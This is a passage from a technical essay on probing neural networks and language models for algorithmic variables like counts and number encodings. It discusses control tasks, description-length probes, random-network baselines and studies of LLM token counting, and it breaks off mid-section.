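Counts recovered from the attention weight on the start token become less precise as they grow. Counts of 3 and 4 correspond to weights of 0.25 and 0.2, a gap of 0.05. For counts of 30 and 31, the gap is about 0.001, so a small disturbance in the attention weights can change a large count without affecting a small one. A program that only compares two counts at the same position doesn't need to convert attention shares to counts, because comparing the shares gives the same result.

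Probing experiments can easily miss the difference between a count and a frequency. If every test string has the same length and the probe reads the last position, the frequency is proportional to the count, so a regression probe recovers the count perfectly from a network that has computed only the frequency. If the strings vary in length, the same frequency corresponds to different counts, and the probe fails unless the network has converted the frequency to a count.

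### Curves

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied a character count in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. To continue text wrapped to a fixed width, the model must track how many characters the current line already contains. A linear regression probe on the residual stream after layer 1 predicted this count with an R² of 0.985.

The count is not encoded numerically, although it appears to be. The researchers averaged the activations after layer 2 for each count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages lay on a twisting curve. Six dimensions held 95 per cent of the variance in these averages. A numerical encoding would need only one dimension, while the best six dimensions of a one-hot code for 150 values would hold only about 4 per cent of the variance.

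Even an R² of 0.985 would leave a typical error of about five characters if all 150 counts were equally common. Softmax probes with a class for each count did no better, with a root mean squared error of 5. Each class's score peaked near its own count, fell with distance, and then rose slightly further out. This pattern fits neither a one-hot code, which would give a single spike, nor a numerical one, which would give a straight line.

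Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons why a single direction would work badly. First, with 150 evenly spaced points on a ray, the last vector would be 150 times as long as the first, and layer normalisation largely removes differences in length. Vectors on a curve can have similar lengths and still be far enough apart to distinguish. Second, the model has to detect when the count is approaching the line width, as described above, and the product of two numbers has no peak there. If the count and the width each lie on a curve, an attention head can rotate the count's curve onto the width's with a small offset, so that the dot product is largest when the line is nearly full.

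In the model's character count, the newline before the current line plays a role similar to that of the start token. Each counting head attends mainly to that newline for the first several tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. The heads switch at different points. Together they estimate the count from the number of tokens and an average token length of about four characters, with a correction for long and short tokens. The output of each first-layer head is almost a straight line, and the curve appears only in their sum.

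Similar curves appear in models with public weights. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, found one in Llama-3.1-8B, where three dimensions held 96.8 per cent of the variance of the averages. Linear probes did best at layer 5, with an R² of 0.86 on counts from 20 to 150. If all counts were equally common, the typical error would be about 14 characters. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* repeated the line-wrapping study on several open models and found features that respond most to a middle range of positions and show no simple linear trend.

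Todd and colleagues describe the curve in Llama as an approximate helix. On an ideal helix, the value v sits at

```
( cos(2πv/T), sin(2πv/T), v/T )
```

so two coordinates go round once every T steps while the third climbs steadily. A regression probe reads v exactly by multiplying the third coordinate by T and ignoring the rotation, and it cannot tell the helix from a line. The yes/no probe gives a more surprising result. The point for v lies exactly halfway between the points for v − T and v + T, so a threshold that accepts v must accept at least one of the others. With T = 10, no linear probe can accept 13 and reject both 3 and 23.

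| Probe or measurement | One-hot | Single number | Ideal helix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on all values | exact | exact | exact |
| Softmax, one class per value | exact | exact | exact |
| Yes/no for a middle value | succeeds | fails | fails if values one turn away on both sides are present |
| Regression from small to large values | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| Dimensions of the averages, K values | K − 1 | 1 | 3 |

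These are the results without noise. In Llama, an ideal helix accounts for only 69 per cent of the variance of individual tokens in the three dimensions.

### Periodic codes

Without its third coordinate, the helix becomes a circle, which gives v only up to multiples of T. A regression probe for v then fails almost completely when v ranges over many turns. A linear probe can still recover v modulo T if it predicts cos(2πv/T) and sin(2πv/T) instead of v.

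Language models represent written numbers partly in this way, with periods of 2, 5 and 10. *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (2024) concluded that models encode numbers linearly or nearly linearly, because probes with a hidden layer had no clear advantage over linear ones. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) disputed this conclusion in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*. The earlier probes estimated the logarithm of a number, and their estimates followed the true value but were seldom exact. Training such a probe does little to correct errors in the last digit. For example, the logarithms of 700 and 701 differ by about 0.0014, so confusing the two adds almost nothing to the squared error.

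Kadlčík and colleagues instead used a classifier built on sine and cosine waves. In its simplest form, the score for the candidate k when the true number is n is

```
Σ_T [ cos(2πn/T) cos(2πk/T) + sin(2πn/T) sin(2πk/T) ]  =  Σ_T cos(2π(n − k)/T)
```

This sum is linear in the activations and is largest at k = n. The numbers 7 and 17 would tie if the only periods were 2, 5 and 10, so the sum also needs longer periods. Because a formula supplies the weights for every k, the probe can identify numbers that were not in its training data. This is essential here because a model has only one initial vector for the token 42, so an ordinary classifier would never have a second example of it.

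On the initial embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999, the wave-based probe was nearly perfect for most of the models tested and more accurate than linear, logarithmic and binary probes. It scored zero on random vectors and on shuffled embeddings. It failed on OLMo 2 32B, whose embeddings barely show the wave pattern. That model still got only 0.05 per cent of additions wrong, so the probe's failure is evidence about the assumed encoding, not about whether the model represents the numbers.

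Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers and Here's Why You Should Care*, extended the method to the hidden layers of six models, using numbers in ordinary sentences. The probes were more than 90 per cent accurate in most cases, again on numbers absent from their training data. Probes trained on ordinary text also worked on artificial arithmetic prompts, but probes trained on those prompts did not work on ordinary text.

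A linear probe may fail to read n mod T from number embeddings even when they have a strong periodic pattern at period T. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used a Fourier transform to measure the power at each period in number embeddings. They proved that a linear probe for n mod T can beat chance only if there is some power at period T or its harmonics, but that its accuracy can be near chance however large that power is. Their construction writes n as r + mT, where r is the remainder, and sets the embedding to Ar + Bm. Changing B does not affect the power at period T, but a large B mixes the remainder classes together. With T = 10, A = 1 and B = 10, the embedding is just n, so a plain number line has some power at period 10 even though a linear probe can hardly read the last digit from it.

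Trained networks also show that more power at period 10 does not guarantee a more accurate probe for the last digit. Fu and colleagues trained a transformer and an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, on the same 10 billion tokens. The LSTM had more power at period 10, but a linear probe for the last digit scored about 0 on it and 85 on the transformer, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. The LSTM's representations of numbers with the same last digit were too widely scattered for the probe to tell the digits apart.

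### Networks built around a known encoding

There is no need to guess how a variable is encoded if the network's design permits only one encoding. Friedman and colleagues (2023) trained networks of this kind, which they called Transformer Programs. Each categorical variable is one-hot, has the same number k of possible values, and occupies its own block of the residual stream. Each head reads one variable as its query, one as its key and one as its value, then writes its output to a new block. It attends to a single token, since an average over several tokens might not be one-hot. A separate type of head counts by adding up ones over the matching positions without dividing, so it returns an integer and not a frequency. The MLPs act as lookup tables. After training, the whole network can be converted into a Python program that gives the same outputs.

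The researchers trained these networks on seven tasks from the RASP literature, with inputs of at most 16 tokens for the bracket tasks and 8 for the others. Accuracy was above 99 per cent on reversal, histograms, sorting and both bracket tasks, 98.4 per cent on the double histogram, and 75.7 per cent on listing tokens in order of frequency. On longer inputs and larger vocabularies, the networks were less accurate than ordinary transformers, by more than 50 percentage points in the hardest setting. The histogram tasks were an exception, possibly because the networks have built-in counting heads.

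The variables of such a network can be read without a probe, but they may not be those of the textbook program. One sorting network became about 300 lines of Python full of rules of thumb. For example, one of its heads looks for a 1 at early output positions and a 4 at late ones, and finding that number makes it more likely to be output there. In a separate test on reversing strings of up to 16 tokens, networks that started from random weights reached about 24 per cent accuracy. When Friedman and colleagues set by hand which variables each part should read and which values should match, two of three runs reached 99.9 per cent, so the encoding could express the textbook program even though training from random weights did not find it.

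*Tracr-Injection* (Vergara-Browne and Soto, 2025) puts known variables into an existing language model, GPT-2-large. The paper uses Tracr to compile three RASP programs, which count the x's in a string, add two numbers, and check that each type of bracket balances separately, so that `[(])` is accepted. GPT-2 is then trained on the task together with a linear map from its residual stream to that of the compiled network. The training objective is to make the two streams match after the map while keeping GPT-2's behaviour on ordinary text close to the original. A variable is decoded by applying the map and taking the largest entry in that variable's one-hot block. At each token of a bracket string, this gives readable values such as the number of opening brackets so far.

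Successful decoding means less here than it would for a frozen network, because the training changed GPT-2 specifically to make the map work. The researchers therefore also added noise to the directions that encode the answer in the bracket task. This hurt accuracy more than equal noise in random directions, which is evidence that the network uses the answer's directions but says little about the counts behind them. Accuracy on new kinds of input gives a broader picture. The comparison is with a GPT-2 trained on the same task without the compiled program:

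| Test inputs | With the program (%) | Without it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Brackets, as in training | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| Brackets, last one removed | 96.6 | 75.3 |
| Brackets, three times as long | 98.5 | 88.6 |
| Counting, as in training | 99.2 | 99.8 |
| Counting, strings of x only | 21.9 | 33.3 |
| Counting, every y replaced by z | 4.6 | 3.0 |
| Addition, as in training | 95.0 | 99.7 |
| Addition, carries through every digit | 47.8 | 49.1 |

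The compiled program clearly helped with brackets but not with counting, even where the compiled network makes no mistakes. Replacing y with z should not affect the number of x's, and it does not change the compiled network's computation, yet it reduced the injected model's accuracy from 99.2 to 4.6 per cent. Vergara-Browne and Soto conclude that the model probably no longer represents the same variables on inputs very different from the training data.

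## Probe expressivity, control tasks and baselines

When a probe recovers a variable, the network may have computed that variable, or the probe may have done so itself. Take a network that receives two tokens, a and b, each either 0 or 1, and a candidate program that computes their parity, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Suppose an attention head copies both tokens to the last position, where a lies along one direction and b along another, and nothing in the network ever combines them. A linear probe for the parity gets at most three of the four possible inputs right. A probe with two hidden units gets all four:

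```
parity = max(0, a + b) − 2 max(0, a + b − 1)
```

The probe succeeds although the network never computes the parity.

The same can happen with any variable of a candidate program, because each one is a function of the input. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if activations preserve the input, a probe with enough capacity and training data can learn any task from them. The range of functions a probe can learn is its *expressivity*. Linear probes are also quite expressive. If different tokens have sufficiently different vectors, a linear probe can memorise an arbitrary label for each token.

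### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang tested how much of a probe's score could come from such memorising. Their probes predicted the part of speech of each word in English text, with 45 possible tags, from the activations of ELMo, a recurrent language model. For the *control task*, they drew a random tag for each distinct word and kept it for every occurrence. If "cat" got the verb tag, every "cat" in the training and test text was labelled a verb. They matched the frequencies of the real tags, so guessing common tags worked about equally well in both tasks. Because these tags were assigned at random, a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and remembering its tag.

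A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task:

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, weight matrix of rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units, dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
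| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The linear probe and the large hidden-layer probe are almost equally accurate on the real tags. But the hidden-layer probe also learned nearly all the random tags, so its 97.3 per cent accuracy on the real ones is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and 12 on the random ones. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was then the most popular way to restrain probes, did not widen the gap between real-tag and random-tag accuracy. Training on fewer sentences did, and so did a penalty on large weights at some settings.

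Selectivity can also change how layers compare. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2) than on its second (96.6), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Most English words have one usual tag, so a probe can get far by recognising the word, which seems to be easier in the first layer. The first layer's higher accuracy may therefore not mean that it represents parts of speech better.

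A random tag makes no sense as a control for some variables, such as those whose value is a position. Hewitt and Liang also probed for the position of the word on which each word depends grammatically. Their control randomly assigned each distinct word one of three rules: always point to itself, to the first word in the sentence, or to the last. A hidden-layer probe scored 92.3 per cent on the real task and 93.0 on the control, a selectivity of −0.7. The same kind of control would work for program variables that point to a position, such as the location of a matching bracket.

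Controls of this kind still catch false positives. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports that hidden-layer probes for an object's colour seemed to succeed on all six language models tested. On one Llama model, the right colour was among the probe's top ten guesses 82.4 per cent of the time, compared with 88.2 per cent for the control probe. Only about eight colours occurred as answers, so a probe could score well by learning the list of colours and ignoring the object.

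### How strong a probe should be

One response to these results is to keep probes weak. A later attention head reads the residual stream through a linear map, so a linear probe can extract roughly the information that such a head could. Barez and colleagues recommend the least expressive probe that works, and advise caution when a linear probe fails but a probe with a hidden layer succeeds.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue for the opposite: use the best probe available, however complex. They define the goal of probing as measuring the information that an activation R carries about a variable T:

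```
I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)
```

H(T) is the uncertainty about T in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once R is known. A probe's expected cross-entropy can't be lower than H(T | R), so subtracting it from H(T) gives a lower bound on the information R carries about T. A better probe gives a tighter bound. On this view, there is no difference between a probe that extracts a variable and one that has "just learned the task".

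Pimentel and colleagues also object to control tasks directly. In real English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same tag, so the control is a simpler sort of problem than the one it is meant to match. Its ideal solution is a lookup table with no trained weights. Preferring selective probes therefore amounts to preferring probes that are bad at memorising, and they see no reason to do that, since memorising words is part of knowing a language.

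They accept that, under their definition, an experiment with a perfect probe would measure the language rather than the network. Processing cannot add information about the input, and two different sentences practically never produce identical activations. The activations of BERT, a transformer language model, therefore contain the same amount of information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence itself.

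Pimentel and colleagues propose measuring the *gain*, the information in an activation beyond that in a vector for the word without its context. For parts of speech, BERT showed a positive gain over fastText, a set of such vectors, in only five of eleven languages. For grammatical dependencies, the gain was positive in every language but never more than about 12 per cent of the total uncertainty. Some estimates were negative, such as −0.13 bits for Turkish parts of speech. The true gain can't be negative, so even the best of 50 tuned probes evidently fell short of the ideal, by an amount that depends on how hard the information is to extract. Pimentel and colleagues concede that ease of extraction is worth studying, and they ask for a rigorous definition of it.

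The information argument is partly right for a candidate program. A variable such as `count` is an exact function of the input, so the activations at all positions together contain it as long as they preserve the input. But the vector at a single position starts with no information about the other tokens, so an unrestricted probe there can show when that information has arrived. After one round of attention, the vector usually contains a blend of everything the head attended to, and a strong enough probe may be able to separate its components. From then on, the useful question is whether the network has put the variable into a form that its later parts can read, and only a restricted probe can help answer that.

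The program's next use of the variable can guide how far to restrict the probe. If the next step uses the variable in a `select`, the query and key matrices, which are linear, must read it, so a linear probe is a fair test. If the next step is an elementwise operation, an MLP reads the variable and could use an encoding that no linear probe can decode, so a linear probe's failure is weaker evidence against the program.

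A researcher can also restrict the probe's input. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, compare several candidate algorithms for predicting sequences that depend on a hidden state. They argue that a probe on the full residual stream tends to detect that a quantity is present, whatever its role, so they project the activations onto their top principal components before probing. This removes many faint traces that a probe might otherwise exploit, but it assumes that the network uses the highest-variance directions, and a network can depend on a direction with very little variance.

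### Accuracy and effort in one score

A probe that needs a thousand hidden units and the whole training set has found something less accessible than an equally accurate probe that needs ten units and a hundred examples. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) combines accuracy and effort in a single number. Suppose Alice has the activations and the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. She can use a probe to compress them, but Bob needs the probe too, so its complexity adds to the number of bits. The total is the *description length*.

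They measure it in two ways. The *variational code* adds the cost of sending the probe's weights to the cost of sending the labels with its help. The *online code* never sends the weights. Alice sends a small block of labels without compression, both of them train the same probe on that block, and she uses it to compress the next block. They then retrain on everything sent so far, and so on. With K classes and blocks ending at t₁, t₂ and so on up to t_S, the last label, the length is

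```
L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ_i log₂ p_i(labels from t_i + 1 to t_(i+1))
```

where p_i is the probability given by the probe trained on the first t_i labels.

Suppose 1,000 labels from eight classes are sent in blocks of 100, 400 and 500. An uncompressed label takes 3 bits, so the first block takes 300 bits. If the variable is easy to read, a probe trained on those 100 examples might already give the right class a probability of 0.9. Each remaining label then takes 0.15 bits, and the total is about 437 bits. If the variable is hard to read, the probe might still give all eight classes equal probability after 100 examples and reach 0.9 only after 500. The middle block then takes 1,200 bits, and the total is about 1,576 bits. The final accuracy is the same in both cases, but the second description is 3.6 times as long.

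Voita and Titov applied this to Hewitt and Liang's tasks with a probe that has two hidden layers of 1,000 units. On ELMo's initial word vectors, which contain no context, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3 per cent) than on the real ones (93.7). This is expected, because a random tag depends only on the word, while a real one can depend on the sentence. But the codes were shorter for the real tags, at 163 kilobits against 267 with the variational code and 173 against 302 with the online code. The variational method also prunes unneeded units from the probe, and it left 33 and 49 units in the two hidden layers for the real tags, against 214 and 137 for the random ones.

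They repeated the comparison with ten sizes of probe. On the initial word vectors, accuracy was higher for the random tags at eight of the ten sizes, while description length was shorter for the real tags at all ten. Description length therefore avoids a practical problem with selectivity, which changes a great deal with the probe's settings. It still depends on the family of probes and, for the variational code, on a prior over weights, so it doesn't define ease independently of the probe. The variational and online codes can also disagree. For coreference (whether two phrases refer to the same thing), the variational code was slightly longer for ELMo's second layer than for a randomly initialised network, 56.8 against 54.3 kilobits, while the online code was shorter, 55 against 65.

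### What random labels measure

Hewitt and Liang designed the control task so that only the probe could learn it. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested this assumption on GPT-2 in *Probing via Prompting*. They replaced GPT-2's weights with random ones, which would leave control accuracy unchanged if it depended only on the probe. They tried a logistic regression (a linear probe), a probe with hidden layers, and a *prompting probe*, which has no classifier on top and instead uses trained vectors placed before the text to steer GPT-2 itself to output the label.

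| Probe | Real tags, trained GPT-2 (%) | Random tags, trained GPT-2 (%) | Real tags, random GPT-2 (%) | Random tags, random GPT-2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 89.6 | 48.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |
| Hidden layers | 94.0 | 69.6 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 13.1 | 7.7 |

Accuracy on the random tags dropped sharply for every probe, so it depends on the network as well as the probe. The prompting probe has the lowest selectivity of the three on the trained network, at about 20 points, yet it seems to learn the least by itself. On the random network, it barely beats always guessing the most common tag, which is right 12.6 per cent of the time.

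A trained network can make random tags easier for a probe to memorise by keeping its representations of different words well separated. Control accuracy therefore measures how well this probe can memorise from these activations. That is still useful, and Hewitt and Liang used it to compare ELMo's layers. But a difference in selectivity between two networks may come from how they represent tokens rather than from the variable under study.

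### Controls for a program's variables

A control task that gives each token type a random label is a poor match for most variables of a candidate program. Bracket strings have only two token types, and any probe can memorise two labels, so the control accuracy is 100 per cent and no variable can have positive selectivity. A large vocabulary makes the control harder, but it still tests the wrong ability. The same letter can have a `count` of 1 in one word and 3 in another, so a probe could not recover the count by memorising a label for each letter.

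A control task should be solvable by the shortcut that the probe might actually be using. Position is a common shortcut, since many variables grow along the sequence. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) deals with a similar problem in probes that predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will lead to the right answer when patched into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do fairly well by detecting only position. In one control, all states at the same position share a random label, which a probe can learn only by recovering the position. Another control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but removes any other link between states and labels. Real probes beat this second control by an average of 0.284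 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a random success above a random failure, and 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

Shuffling labels across whole inputs is much less informative. A shuffled label has no connection to its input, so no probe, however expressive, can predict it on new inputs. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), control probes with shuffled labels scored between 0.498 and 0.502 on parity, where guessing gives 0.5. On a task that tracks rearrangements of three objects, they scored between 0.175 and 0.179, where the best guess from position alone gives 0.177. Subtracting such a control therefore only subtracts the chance level. In *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* (2026), probe accuracy rose by 26.71 percentage points between the input embedding and the end of the first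 layer, and selectivity rose by 26.70. The researchers recognise that this control doesn't measure the probe's capacity. They limit capacity separately by giving the probe the same linear form as the network's own output heads, because a probe with a hidden layer already reached its ceiling on the embedding.

A better control for a program variable is a *decoy*, another function of the same input that is about as hard to compute but that the task does not need. In sorting, `target` counts the tokens in the list that are smaller than the current one, and a convenient decoy counts those that come before it in a random ordering of the alphabet. With the order 3, 1, 2, the list 3 1 2 has decoy values 0 1 2 and targets 2 0 1. In lists of n distinct numbers, both variables take each value from 0 to n − 1 equally often, and both require comparing each token with every other token.

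A flexible probe that finds target positions in the sorting-by-counting network described earlier can also find the decoy values. If it scores similarly on both, the probe has probably learned the mapping itself. If it recovers the real targets much better, the network has organised its activations around the true order, though this may be only because the network represents large and small numbers differently. The researcher should therefore also compare both scores with how well the token alone predicts each value.

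Networks also encode things they do not need, so a decodable decoy does not prove that the probe is too strong. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in the past tense, so that tense could not help. For one type of recurrent encoder, a probe still identified the tense of new sentences with 82.8 per cent accuracy, against 82.9 when the training data contained both tenses and 50 for guessing. Most of the accuracy above chance came from pretrained word vectors. When the encoders started from random word vectors and trained on ordinary data, accuracy fell from 82.5 to 61.4 per cent, which is still above chance.

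Either explanation for a decodable decoy weakens the case for the real variable, since the probe would be finding values the task does not require. Ravichander and colleagues' design is also easy to copy with small transformers on formal tasks. A researcher can train a second network with the same architecture on the same strings, but for a task that does not involve the variable, and run the same probe on both networks.

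### What the raw input already predicts

Some variables are easy to guess from information available before the network computes anything. We can calculate exactly how easy this is for the rank of a number in an unsorted list.

Let a list contain n independent values, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and take a token with value x. Each of the other n − 1 values is smaller than x with probability x, so the expected rank, counting from 0, is (n − 1)x. A linear probe that reads only x can predict this exactly. The variance of x is 1/12, and the variance of the rank, which is equally likely to be any integer from 0 to n − 1, is (n² − 1)/12. The probe's score is the share of the second variance that its predictions capture:

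```
R² = [(n − 1)² / 12] / [(n² − 1) / 12] = (n − 1) / (n + 1)
```

For a list of 10 values, this R² is 9/11, or about 0.82, and reaching it requires no comparison between tokens. For 100 values it is 0.98. A linear probe on the initial embeddings can reach these scores if some direction there represents the size of the number. An R² of 0.82 for `target` in a trained sorter of 10 numbers is therefore no evidence that the network computes target positions. An R² of 0.90 is some evidence, but it closes less than half of the gap between 0.82 and 1.

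Exact accuracy is a more demanding score than R² here. In a list of 10, the best guess from x alone gives the right rank only 37 per cent of the time, against 10 per cent for random guessing. If a network computes target positions, a probe should get close to 100 per cent. On the test lists described earlier, which all contain the same number at different ranks, the baseline R² for that number drops to 0.

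The baseline has to be as flexible as the probe it checks. In a left-to-right network, the expected number of smaller tokens before a token with value x at position i (counting from 0) is i times x. A linear regression on position and value can't represent this product, so it would understate how well the raw input predicts the count, and a probe on the activations might beat it just by multiplying. A small MLP given the token and its position is a fairer baseline.

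### Untrained networks and dead salmon

A raw-input baseline doesn't account for what the architecture computes without training. An untrained transformer usually has small weights, so its attention scores are close to 0 and the softmax spreads attention almost evenly over the positions each head can attend to. The head's output is then roughly the average of the value vectors at those positions. For a bracket string, that average moves along a fixed direction as the share of opening brackets changes, apart from a term that depends only on the position. A linear probe can therefore read the share of opening brackets, the first quantity in the depth program, from an untrained network.

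Comparing a trained network with an untrained one of the same architecture shows what training adds. The difference in probe accuracy can be small. Hewitt and Liang ran ELMo's word vectors through an untrained recurrent network and got 96.3 per cent on parts of speech, against 96.6 for the second layer of the trained network. The trained layer had higher selectivity, at 31.4 against 20.6. Voita and Titov found accuracies of 97.8 per cent for ELMo's first layer and 95.7 for a version with random weights above the word vectors, but the variational code was 209 kilobits for the trained layer and 273 for the random one. Probes can also read programs' intermediate values from untrained networks. *Represented Is Not Computed* (Darade and Thorat, 2026) reports this for several steps of an arithmetic formula in untrained transformers.

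*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) turns this comparison into a statistical test. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed a dead salmon photographs of people in social situations and scanned its brain. Standard analysis found spots that appeared to respond, because it tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. Méloux et al. produced a similar result in AI. They gave film reviews to a BERT with random weights, and a simple probe predicted better than chance whether each review was positive.

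Their remedy is to run the whole analysis on B randomised networks and see how often one of them scores at least as well as the trained network:

```
p = (1 + number of random networks that score as well) / (B + 1)
```

The test with 100 random copies of BERT gave different results for sentiment and parts of speech. Sentiment probes on every trained layer did much better than guessing, but none was distinguishable from the probes on random networks. For parts of speech, only the probes on the middle layers were distinguishable. The other layers may still contain the information, since much of it is already available from the word vectors and survives a pass through random layers. The test shows only that training did not measurably improve on that in those layers.

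How much of the network to randomise depends on the question. Méloux and colleagues also probed Pythia-160M, a small language model, for the latitude and longitude of places from their names. This time they kept the trained word embeddings and randomised only the transformer layers. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45. Random layers reduced this to about 0.38 by the final layer, while the trained layers raised it slightly. This comparison isolates what the layers contribute. It is the right control when a candidate program claims that a certain layer computes the variable, because randomising the embeddings too would credit the layer with anything the embeddings had learned.

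Other possible comparisons include partly trained networks and random rotations of the activations. Rotations are no use for checking an ordinary linear probe, because rotating the probe's weights to match gives exactly the same score.

Testing a candidate program's variables at many layers requires a correction for multiple comparisons, which was the original lesson of the dead salmon study. A researcher who probes for four variables at twelve layers runs 48 tests and should expect two or three to fall below p = 0.05 even if the network has learned none of the variables. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.05/48, or about 0.001. With B random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/(B + 1), so reaching that threshold takes at least 959 random networks. This takes a lot of compute for a large language model but little for the small transformers in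 most of this work, since the random networks need no training.

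## Token counts in language models

A language model asked how many times "apple" appears in a list has to compute the histogram program's `count` for one word. It needs the count by the last token of the prompt, where it predicts its answer, so researchers usually probe there.

Language models count tokens badly. Dai and Fan (2026, *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*) asked 205 models to count identical items in longer and longer lists. The models lost count at a median length of 50 items, and the best one at 627. A probe could show whether a model that miscounts lacks the count or has it and fails to report it, and several studies from 2026 conclude that the model has it. In many of their experiments, however, the count rises in step with the length of the list, the position of the last token or the number of tokens the model has written, so a probe that reads one of these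 instead would score just as well.

### Lists of one repeated word

In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) tested two Llama-3.2 models (1 and 3 billion parameters) and three Qwen2.5 models (1.5, 3 and 7 billion). When the prompt contained "apple" ten times, separated by spaces, the two larger Qwen models answered 10. The smaller Llama and the smallest Qwen answered 8, and the larger Llama answered 14.

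Venkatesh trained a ridge probe (a linear regression with a penalty on large weights) at every layer, using 13 prompts with 3 to 15 repetitions. Each prompt served as the test case for a probe fitted to the other 12. In the smallest Llama, R² was above 0.99 from the first layer on. In the smallest Qwen, it was 0.70 to 0.90 in the first eight layers and 0.96 to 0.99 in the late layers where the wrong answer settled.

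Venkatesh looked for the source of the wrong answer with the *logit lens*, which applies a model's output matrix to activations from earlier layers to show what the model would answer if it stopped there. In the smallest Llama, the top-ranked number was 12 before layer 14 (of 16), still 12 after that layer's attention, and 8 after its MLP. The other two failing models had similar MLPs at 86 to 93 per cent of their depth. Venkatesh concludes that a late MLP overwrites a correct count with a fixed wrong answer.

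This claim is too strong for the smallest Llama. The leading number before layer 14 was 12 for every list length tested from 7 to 15, so the MLP replaced one wrong number with another. Setting the MLP's output to zero never corrected a wrong answer. The model still answered 8 for lists of 9 to 11 words, and it switched to 16 for lists of 12 and 15. The evidence is better for the larger Llama. There, Venkatesh replaced the layer 26 MLP's output with its average over lists of distinct words. For lists of 8, 9, 10, 11, 12 and 15 words, the model then answered 8, 9, 11, 11, 13 and 14, which is never off by more than one. Something that tracks the number of words evidently reaches the output when this MLP's usual contribution is removed.

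The probe could not distinguish the number of apples from the length of the list or the position of the last token. In all 13 probe prompts, every word in the list is "apple", so the count equals the length of the list, and each extra apple also moves the last token one place further from the start.

The R² of −0.17 at the initial embeddings doesn't rule out position as an explanation for the probe's later success. These models have no position vectors in their embeddings, so the last token has the same initial vector in all 13 prompts. A probe with a constant input can only predict the mean of its 12 training labels, so each error is 13/12 times the true value's distance from the overall mean. The R² is then 1 − (13/12)², or −0.17, matching the reported score. Position can affect the vector only once attention begins, which is also when the probe begins to succeed.

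A head that spreads its attention evenly, as heads in an untrained transformer roughly do, is enough to produce an R² of 0.99 after one round of attention. Suppose a prompt has n apples and 30 other tokens. The share of attention on the apples is n/(30 + n), which rises from 0.09 for 3 apples to 0.33 for 15. A straight line through the shares for these 13 counts fits n with an R² of 0.99.

Venkatesh also trained probes on lists of distinct words. In the middle layers, their average error was 0.29 to 0.52, compared with 0.09 to 0.25 for repeated words. Venkatesh interprets this as evidence that the model encodes the count more cleanly for repeated words, where it answers wrongly. But the repeated-word prompts differ only in the number of apples, while lists of distinct words also differ in their words, so the count would be easier to probe in the repeated lists in any case.

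One test separates count from length. Its list had nine apples and one banana, and all five models miscounted the apples. Qwen2.5-3B, which had correctly counted ten apples, answered 10 again, the length of the list. It does not simply output the length, since it answered 0 for a list of ten bananas, but a model that gets uniform lists right may still rely partly on length. The probes covered only lists of one repeated word and lists of distinct words, so they give no evidence about mixed lists like this one.

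In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) asked seven chat models how many items were in each of 520 lists of 3 to 15 common words. The models were right on 30 to 89 per cent of the lists, while a linear probe on the last layer, with its prediction rounded to a whole number, was right on 92 to 98 per cent. On the lists that the models got wrong, the probe was still right 85 to 96 per cent of the time, compared with about 7 per cent for a probe trained on shuffled labels.

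The remaining alternative explanation is that the models track the number of tokens, which grows with the number of words. When Ait Hou and colleagues replaced the words with random strings, which have about four times as many tokens per item, all seven models became more accurate. The models' answers therefore depend on items and not just on tokens, though the main probe results come from common words alone. The probe also failed on lists longer than those it was trained on, but it would have worked on them if the activations contained a simple number line.

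### Rewriting nine rows of the output matrix

*The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (Garcia, 2026) uses prompts in which the count is independent of passage length. Each prompt is a passage followed by a question, such as how many cats the passage mentions. Every count (1, 2, 3, 5, 8 or 12) occurs with every combination of four passage lengths, three levels of distracting animals and three ways of spacing the mentions.

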